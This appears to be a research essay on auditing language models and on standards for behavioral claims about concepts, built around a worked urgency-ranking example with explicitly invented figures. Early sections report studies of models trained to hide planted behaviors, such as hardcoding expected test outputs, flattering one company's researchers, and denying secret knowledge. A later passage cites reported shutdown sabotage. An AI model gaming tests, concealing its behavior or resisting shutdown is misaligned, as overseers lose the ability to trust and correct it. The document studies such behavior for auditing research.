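How well white-box tools did depended on how the researchers had trained the model. When they planted the behavior with documents and used the simpler training against revealing it, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. When they planted it with conversations instead, the figures were 34.4% and 33.5%. When the training also penalized answers that revealed the behavior, white-box tools did worse than conversation alone by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

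The most successful black-box tools don't need the weights, but they do need more access than an ordinary chat service provides. To have the model continue plain text or write the user's side of a conversation, the investigator has to control the raw text that goes into it, and developers are withdrawing prefill from some of their models. An automated tool that relied on test conversations reached only 30.9%, though its scenarios were mostly about sabotage and fitted few of the planted behaviors.

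The best tools also gained most on models trained with documents, because continuing plain text resembles that training. On the hardest group, which combined demonstrations with the stronger training against revealing them, no tool beat conversation by more than 2.1 points.

The average also hides cases where a particular tool mattered. On one model that was skeptical of AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs by conversation and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 runs with a tool that describes hidden states in words, and in 15 with either of two black-box tools. No white-box tool helped with another behavior, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. But when the investigator had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the imaginary users often said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator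 then compared the model's replies to users from different companies and found the favoritism.

### From evidence to a conclusion

Some tools produced good evidence, but the investigator failed to use it to find the correct answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In two thirds of the runs that offered the tool for continuing plain text, the investigator never used it. Steering the model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the investigator pursued these false leads.

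Even relevant evidence may not lead an investigator to the right hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder listed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Black-box evidence led to similar mistakes. Summaries of one model's conversations described its growing enthusiasm, which the investigator mistook for a tendency to agree with the user.

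The success rates therefore measure the tool and the investigator together. A low rate for sparse autoencoders doesn't show that the hidden states lacked the evidence. Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the leading models of late 2026, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better investigators may need less help using their tools.

### Secret knowledge

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted facts in models instead of behaviors. They trained one kind of model to give hints about a secret word, another to follow an encoded instruction in its prompt, and a third to answer as if the user were a particular gender. They also trained all three kinds to deny having this knowledge. A smaller model then tried to guess the secret with help from different methods.

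The best methods were black-box ones that started the model's reply for it or had it write the user's side of the conversation. They found the encoded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. White-box methods also improved the guesses in these two settings, but by less. No method worked well by itself when the researchers asked directly for the secret word.

Cywiński and colleagues suggest that the white-box results were weaker because a model can refuse a direct question without using the secret, which may then be missing from its hidden states. When the model was using its secret, for example to give hints, white-box methods helped in most settings. The same readings from the original model, before the secret was planted, gave almost no help, so the evidence came from the planted knowledge.

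White-box methods looked much better on the secret word in an earlier draft of the paper. The researchers had trained two kinds of model almost entirely on material related to the secret, which biased the models' hidden states towards it even in unrelated conversations. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated chat, and the advantage shrank. How well a white-box method works can therefore depend on how the researchers planted the answer.

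### Do these results apply to ordinary concepts?

A model learns a concept like negation from a vast amount of varied text, while researchers plant a behavior by training the model briefly on one subject. Sheshadri and colleagues note that such training changes a small part of the model's representations in ways that are easy to interpret. Cywiński and colleagues expect secrets that arise more naturally to be spread more widely through the network. Both points suggest white-box tools could do worse on ordinary concepts than on these planted behaviors.

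These experiments may understate how well black-box methods work in some ways and overstate it in others. Nobody trains a model to conceal how it handles negation, so an experimenter studying negation has no resistance to overcome and can simply ask many varied questions. But the investigator in AuditBench had to describe what a model does, and the right prompt can reveal a behavior, so black-box tools had a good chance of doing best. If the task had been to say which hidden states produced the flattery, or whether the same state produced it in every conversation, 58% of the runs could not have succeeded by prompting alone.

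The results apply best to questions about which behaviors a model has, and varied prompts are a strong method for those questions even for someone who has the weights. They are much weaker evidence about whether a model encodes a concept, uses it causally or represents it in a single format. The omelette is the most relevant case for those claims because the question was why the model added chocolate, but it is only one example.

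When a model learns concepts through ordinary training, researchers also have no known right answer to check their findings against. Othello models are a partial exception, since researchers know the true board and can check a probe against it square by square. For animacy or negation in a large language model, they can only check a white-box finding against other internal tests and the model's answers to new inputs.

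## What standards should a claim about concepts meet when only behavior is available?

Someone with only API access to a model can't run these internal tests, so they need standards they can meet using the model's answers alone. Most of the published guidance comes from research on benchmarks and from psychology. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks. They assessed construct validity, which is how well a score supports claims about the ability the test is meant to measure. Of the papers they read, 78.2% defined that ability, 53.4% gave evidence that the test measured it, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These figures are approximate because reviewers who coded the same paper agreed only moderately.

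Lin's "dual-validity" framework sets two standards for psychological studies of models. The model's answers must validly measure the concept, and the experiment must show that the edit to the input caused the change in the answers. Stronger claims need more evidence under both standards.

A perturbation study that applies this guidance would have eight parts:

| Part | Reason | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
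| State the concept and the grade of claim | The grade determines what evidence would be enough | Some claims turn out to be out of reach |
| Write down rival explanations and what each predicts | A result favors a claim only if its rivals predict something else | Time, and knowledge of the shortcuts models take |
| Choose edits that separate the rivals | More edits of one kind can leave the same rivals standing | More versions of each prompt to write and check |
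| Add control edits that should change nothing | Almost any edit can shift the output a little | At least one more version of each prompt |
| Report the blind baseline | A model that ignores the input can still score well | Almost nothing |
| Repeat across wordings, runs and dates | One wording or one day may be unusual | More calls, and a delay |
| Predict results on new cases before running them | An explanation is easy to fit to results after the fact | New cases, which are only new once |
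| Rehearse the method on an open-weight model, preferably before the main run | It shows whether the method can find a known answer | Computing power and expertise |

### Stating the claim

Suppose a company uses a model to rank customer messages so that its staff can answer the most pressing ones first. A researcher who can access the model only through an API wants to claim that it uses a concept of urgency. Taken literally, this is a claim of causal use, which prompts can't establish. The researcher can instead test a claim of generalization, that the ranking follows urgency across different wordings and contexts. To do so, the researcher has to define urgency, for example as "how much a late reply would harm the customer", and specify which messages the claim covers, such as English messages about orders, bills and repairs.

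A test named after a concept doesn't necessarily measure it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. One of the benchmarks, BBQ, is meant to measure social bias. For example, a model might read that Maria and John often go to the gym together and be asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy rankings correlated more with those of reasoning benchmarks than with those of other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average.

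Desai and colleagues also found that a shared scoring method predicted the similarity of two benchmarks' rankings better than a shared concept did. They didn't correct for general ability, which raises a model's scores on many tests and may explain some of the overlap between concepts. Their results still show why a researcher should compare a ranking test with other measures of urgency, and with measures of other concepts, before calling it a test of urgency.

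*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) defaults to naming a measure after the behavior it records. For instance, Lin calls a measure "self-referential response consistency" instead of "selfhood". The equivalent here would be "ranking by the cost of delay", which is clumsy but harder to misread.

### Rivals and the edits that separate them

Researchers can misinterpret behavior when they don't test rival explanations, as *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) shows with a recent example. Schlatter and colleagues reported that some models sabotaged attempts to shut them down, and described this as self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda then found that much of the behavior came from ambiguous instructions and incentives to finish the task. An older example from psychology is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic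 in the early 1900s but was responding to cues its owner gave without realizing it (*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, 2025).

For the ranking model, the researcher writes down three rivals:

- A keyword spotter moves a message up if it contains the word "urgent".
- A deadline reader moves a message up if it mentions a date or time that is close.
- A constant ranker ignores what the messages say, for example by returning them in the order it received them.

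One of the test messages, sent in January, is *Urgent: please send the invoice for my blue chair by Friday.* The table shows whether each explanation predicts that an edit will move this message down the ranking.

| Edit | Concept of urgency | Keyword spotter | Deadline reader | Constant ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "Urgent" | Down | Down | Same | Same |
| Paraphrase it as "Needed quickly" | Same | Down | Same | Same |
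| Negate it: "Not urgent" | Down | Same | Same | Same |
| Move the deadline: "by June" | Down | Same | Down | Same |
| Change an irrelevant detail: "green chair" | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Deleting "urgent" is the obvious experiment, but it can't separate the concept from the keyword spotter. The word carries real information about what the customer needs, so a model with a perfect grasp of urgency should also move the message down when it is gone. Two explanations can be separated only by an edit for which they make different predictions:

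| Explanations | Edits that separate them |
|---|---|
| Concept and keyword spotter | Paraphrase, negation, deadline |
| Concept and deadline reader | Deletion, negation |
| Concept and constant ranker | Deletion, negation, deadline |
| Keyword spotter and deadline reader | Deletion, paraphrase, deadline |
| Keyword spotter and constant ranker | Deletion, paraphrase |
| Deadline reader and constant ranker | Deadline |

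This check serves the same purpose for words as the rank condition of Khanbayov and colleagues serves for quantities. It is free, takes a few minutes, and can show that an experiment is pointless before anyone runs it.

Some rival explanations make predictions too similar to distinguish with a table of expected increases and decreases. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote their rival explanations as mathematical models. They had language models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. One candidate strategy mixes the two choices without learning, and another learns which choice pays. A third predicts the employer's next choice from past ones, and the most sophisticated also accounts for how the employer reacts to the employee's choices. The researchers fitted each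 strategy to the recorded choices, compared how well each predicted them, and checked whether the best one could reproduce the observed behavior. This method works through an API because it needs only the model's choices. But it takes expertise and many rounds of play, and it can identify the best strategy only among the candidates tested.

### Controls

Changing the blue chair to a green one is a control edit. It is about as large as the other edits, but none of the listed explanations predicts an effect. If it moves the message by two positions, a two-position change after deleting "urgent" means little. *CogBias* (2026) tests for cognitive bias in a similar way, by writing every item with and without the information that should trigger the bias.

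Controls that are expected to have no effect sometimes have one. Some studies have found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Gupta and colleagues instead trained a small Llama model on harmless but unusual material, such as unpopular tastes in art, and 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A study without this control could attribute all the bad behavior to the harmful content of the training examples.

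A control also can't catch everything an edit implies. Lin describes an experiment in which a model was told a product cost $8 instead of $5, and inferred that competitors' prices had changed too. Similarly, "by June" may suggest both that there is more time and that the invoice is less important. The researcher can reduce this problem by moving deadlines in several ways, including some that keep the reason for the deadline in the message.

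### Baselines and repeats

The numbers in the rest of this example are invented. The researcher writes 60 messages and makes the five edits to each, which gives six versions per message. In every call, the prompt lists one version and nine other messages in random order, and the model ranks all ten, with position 1 meaning "answer first".

A model that ignores the messages would put the test message at position 5.5 on average and in the top three 30% of the time, which gives the blind baselines. The researcher should also report baselines for simple shortcuts. For example, if urgent messages tend to be short, one baseline is how well a rule that puts the shortest message first would do.

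Ivanova's *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) uses the Winograd Schema Challenge to show how much a baseline can reveal. In this test, a model has to work out what "it" refers to in sentences like "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too small". Models were over 90% accurate by 2020. Other researchers then removed the words for the trophy and the suitcase, or the whole first half of the sentence, so that nothing in the text pointed to either answer. The models still beat chance, so part of their success came from associations between words.

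The researcher then repeats the ranking with three wordings of the instruction on two dates, making two calls for each wording on each date. That makes 12 calls for each of the 360 messages, or 4,320 in all. At about 500 tokens per prompt, the input would total about 2 million tokens, which most research groups can afford. Writing and checking the messages would probably take more effort than running the calls.

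Repeats are still necessary when the temperature is set to 0. Lin points out that answers can vary even then because of rounding and changes to the provider's systems, and that setting the temperature to 0 doesn't test sensitivity to wording. Some research software also stores the reply to a prompt and returns it when the same prompt is sent again, so the researcher has to turn this off to get real repeats.

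The 12 calls about one message aren't 12 independent pieces of evidence, because they share whatever is peculiar about that message. The researcher should average them and calculate

95% margin ≈ 2 × s ÷ √(number of messages)

where s is the standard deviation of the average change from one message to another. With s = 2 positions and 60 messages, the margin is ±0.5. If all the calls about a message gave the same result, counting them as 720 separate observations would shrink the margin to ±0.15 without adding any information. Lin cites a warning that errors of this kind can make margins too small by a factor of three or more.

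Rankings are easy to score, but scoring free-text answers adds another source of variation. Gupta and colleagues scored one set of answers for misalignment in several ways, varying the judge model and how they treated borderline scores. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. If a study needs a judge, its repeats should therefore include different judges.

### Predictions and results

Calls are cheap enough for a researcher to try dozens of edits and report the ones that worked. Lin therefore recommends registering the plan in advance, including the main comparisons, the number of runs and the limits of the claim. Suppose the researcher has registered the table of predictions and decided that "same" means a change of less than one position and "down" means a drop of more than one, in both cases after allowing for the margin. The results are:

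| Edit | Average move down the list | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Delete "Urgent" | 1.9 | ±0.5 |
| Paraphrase | 0.3 | ±0.4 |
| Negate | 3.6 | ±0.6 |
| Move the deadline | 2.7 | ±0.6 |
| Irrelevant detail | 0.1 | ±0.3 |

All five results match the predictions for a concept of urgency, and every rival explanation fails to predict at least two of them. The paraphrase result is especially strong evidence against the keyword spotter. Paraphrasing removes the word "urgent" just as deletion does, so a keyword spotter should have moved the message down by about 1.9 positions again.

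But the researcher considered few rival explanations. A more elaborate rule that recognizes many phrases for urgency, reverses its verdict after "not", and reads deadlines would also get all five edits right. The researcher therefore needs cases where this rule and the concept would give different answers. Lin reports a test of this kind in which GPT-4 was 97.5% accurate on a question about someone's false belief when an object was *in* a box, but 0% accurate when the object was *on* the box.

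The researcher writes 40 pairs of messages with no urgent phrases or deadlines, such as *Water is coming through my kitchen ceiling* and *Water came through my kitchen ceiling last spring*. The first message should rank higher in most pairs if the model uses the concept, and in about half if it responds only to urgent phrases and deadlines. The first message ranks higher in 33 of the 40 pairs (83%, 95% interval 68% to 91%).

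Another 40 pairs test the opposite case. In one pair, *I read your page on urgent repairs on Friday, nice photos* contains an urgent word and a day of the week but doesn't need a quick answer, and it is compared with *I read your page on garden repairs in June, nice photos*. A model that ranked only by urgency would put the first message higher in about half the pairs, while one that responded only to phrases would nearly always put it higher. The first message ranked higher in 29 of the 40 pairs (73%, with an interval from 57% to 84%). So the concept alone doesn't explain the ranking, because urgent-sounding words still move messages up when nothing is urgent.

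Predictions should cover the model's mistakes as well as the direction of each effect. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 54 open-weight models text versions of 13 psychological tasks. One task asks the model to say when an item matches the one a fixed number of steps earlier. Like people, the models gave more false alarms for near-matches than for control items. But they also gave far more false alarms than people did for ordinary items that didn't match. A researcher who checked only the direction of the effect would have concluded that the models behaved like people.

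### The strongest conclusion

The data would permit a statement like this one:

*On the two test dates, this version of the model ranked English messages about orders, bills and repairs largely by urgency. This held across three wordings of the instruction, and for messages without urgent phrases or deadlines. Words such as "urgent" also moved messages up when nothing was urgent.*

This is a claim of generalization, with a stated range and a known exception. It leaves open whether the model uses a concept of urgency, because the ranking may follow something else that accompanies urgency in these messages, such as seriousness. A leaking ceiling is both urgent and serious. To separate the two, the researcher would need messages about serious problems that can wait, such as a large billing error on an account that isn't due for months.

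### Rehearsing the method

The researcher cannot independently check this conclusion on the closed model, but can check the method elsewhere. The simplest way is to write the keyword spotter, the deadline reader and the constant ranker as short programs and run the whole experiment on them. If the analysis misidentifies the deadline reader as a keyword spotter, something is wrong with the messages or the scoring.

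A better rehearsal uses an open-weight model. A colleague could train copies of the model to follow known rules, as AuditBench did with other behaviors, without telling the researcher which copy follows which rule. The researcher then tries to identify the rules from the rankings alone. It would also help to run the experiment on an ordinary open model and then test its hidden states. If replacing the state for "came through last spring" with the state for "is coming through" moves the message up the ranking, the model's hidden states give some support to the behavioral conclusion about that model.

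Success on a test model would show that the method can work, but not that the closed model has the same mechanism, because two networks can behave alike and differ inside. A failure is more informative, because if the method finds a concept of urgency in a model trained to spot keywords, nobody should trust it on the closed model.

Ivanova even sees an argument for stopping cognitive tests on closed models altogether, because outsiders can't check such a model's training data or be sure of testing the same model again later. She expects people to continue anyway, since closed models are often the most capable and widely used. She suggests preferring open models for basic questions about cognition and using closed ones for applied questions about performance and safety.

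### What each design can support

| Design | Highest grade of claim | Wording to use | Wording to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| One edit to one message, with many calls | Sensitivity, for that message | "Deleting 'urgent' moved this message down two places." | "The model recognizes urgent messages." |
| One kind of edit to many messages, with controls | Sensitivity | "Deleting 'urgent' usually moves a message down." | "The model ranks by urgency." |
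| Edits that separate the listed rivals, with controls and a blind baseline | Generalization, over the wordings tested | "The ranking followed urgency in these messages and didn't fit three simpler rules." | "The model understands urgency." |
| The same, with new cases predicted in advance and repeats across wordings and dates | Generalization, over a wider stated range | "This version ranked such messages largely by urgency on both dates." | "The model uses a concept of urgency." |
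| The same, with a rehearsal on an open model | Generalization (no higher for the closed model) | "The method also identified known rules in an open model." | "The closed model works in the same way." |
| A probe with controls (needs weights) | Encoding | "The hidden states carry information about urgency." | "The model relies on this information." |
| Changes to the hidden states (needs weights) | Causal use | "Changing this state changed the ranking as urgency predicts." | "This is how the model represents urgency." |
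| The same probe and changes in many contexts (needs weights) | Single format, over the contexts tested | "The same state carried urgency in all the contexts tested." | "The model has one representation of urgency." |

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, draw the line in the same place. They distinguish behavioral, representational and mechanistic evidence, and note that changes to a test's wording narrow down the possible explanations but remain indirect. Lin's workflow likewise requires interventions such as activation patching only for the strongest kind of claim, that a model works in the way a human mind does. The exception for behavior is the theorem about capable agents, whose choices do establish encoding, but only if the agent meets demanding conditions that nobody can verify for a typical chatbot.

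### What a null result shows

Suppose deleting "urgent" had moved messages by an average of 0.1 positions, with a margin of ±0.3. The researcher could say that the average effect on these messages was probably smaller than half a position. If the registered claim predicted a drop of more than one position, this result would count against it. But it wouldn't show that the model lacks a concept of urgency, because the ranking may depend on other parts of the message.

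A null result is also worth little if the experiment was too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, a researcher needs roughly

number of messages = (2.8 × s ÷ smallest effect of interest)²

With s = 2, an experiment needs about 32 messages to detect a change of one position and about 126 to detect a change of half a position. An experiment with 10 messages could easily miss an effect that matters to customers.

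The researcher should also include an edit that is sure to change the output if the test works, such as an instruction to put one particular message first. If that changes nothing either, the output may be the same whatever the input. Hou and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked models to bet on their own answers. Most models always chose the same wager, including models that classified items accurately. The wagers alone would have suggested that these models couldn't tell the items apart.

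Even a large, well-controlled null result is mainly evidence about performance, or what the model did under the tested conditions. It is much weaker evidence about competence, the underlying ability. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of a model that can't reply in the required format but still gives the right completion a higher probability. Lin describes a failure caused only by the wording of the question. GPT-4 did badly on a test about social blunders when Strachan and colleagues asked whether a character knew something, but did well when they asked whether the character was *more likely* to have known or not. It had probably avoided committing to an answer when asked the first question.

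Khanbayov and colleagues cite an argument by Barnett and Thiergart that behavioral tests can't set an upper limit on what a model can do. That seems right for any finite set of prompts, because a better prompt might always reveal more. If several different tests find no sign of an ability, the model is less likely to have it, especially if the same tests detect it in other models. Researchers who get this result should write "we found no sign that the ranking follows urgency under these prompts" and list the prompts.

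### Are these standards too costly for routine audits?

An auditor might object that this procedure is unrealistic, because an audit may cover dozens of properties in a few weeks and the developer may replace the model soon afterwards. Lin concedes that a test validated on one version of a model may not work on the next. Desai and colleagues needed about 1,050 hours on high-end graphics processors to collect their data.

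Lin replies that the friction is deliberate, because fragile findings cause more trouble in the long run than careful work does now. That is plausible, but Lin gives no figures. A stronger reply is that the amount of work depends on the claim. An auditor who reports only that deleting "urgent" moves messages down needs controls and enough messages, but no new cases and no open model. Bean and colleagues accept that some benchmarks won't meet every item on their checklist, and ask for an explanation of each skipped item, which takes very little time. Researchers can also share the expensive parts. Desai and colleagues released their data so that the developer of a new benchmark can run it on some of the same models and compare the results at a relatively low cost.

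A reduced version of the urgency experiment could use 30 messages in four versions: the original, the paraphrase, the negation and the irrelevant detail. Running each version four times would take 480 calls. These edits distinguish the concept from all three rivals, but not the deadline reader from the constant ranker. Thirty messages are just about enough to detect a change of one position. When the developer updates the model, the auditor can rerun the same messages in an afternoon.

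Many audits don't need a claim about concepts. If the company only wants to know whether the ranking is good enough, its staff can rank a random sample of real messages and compare their order with the model's. Bean and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks like this one. The result would apply only to messages like those in the sample, which are the ones the company has to answer.
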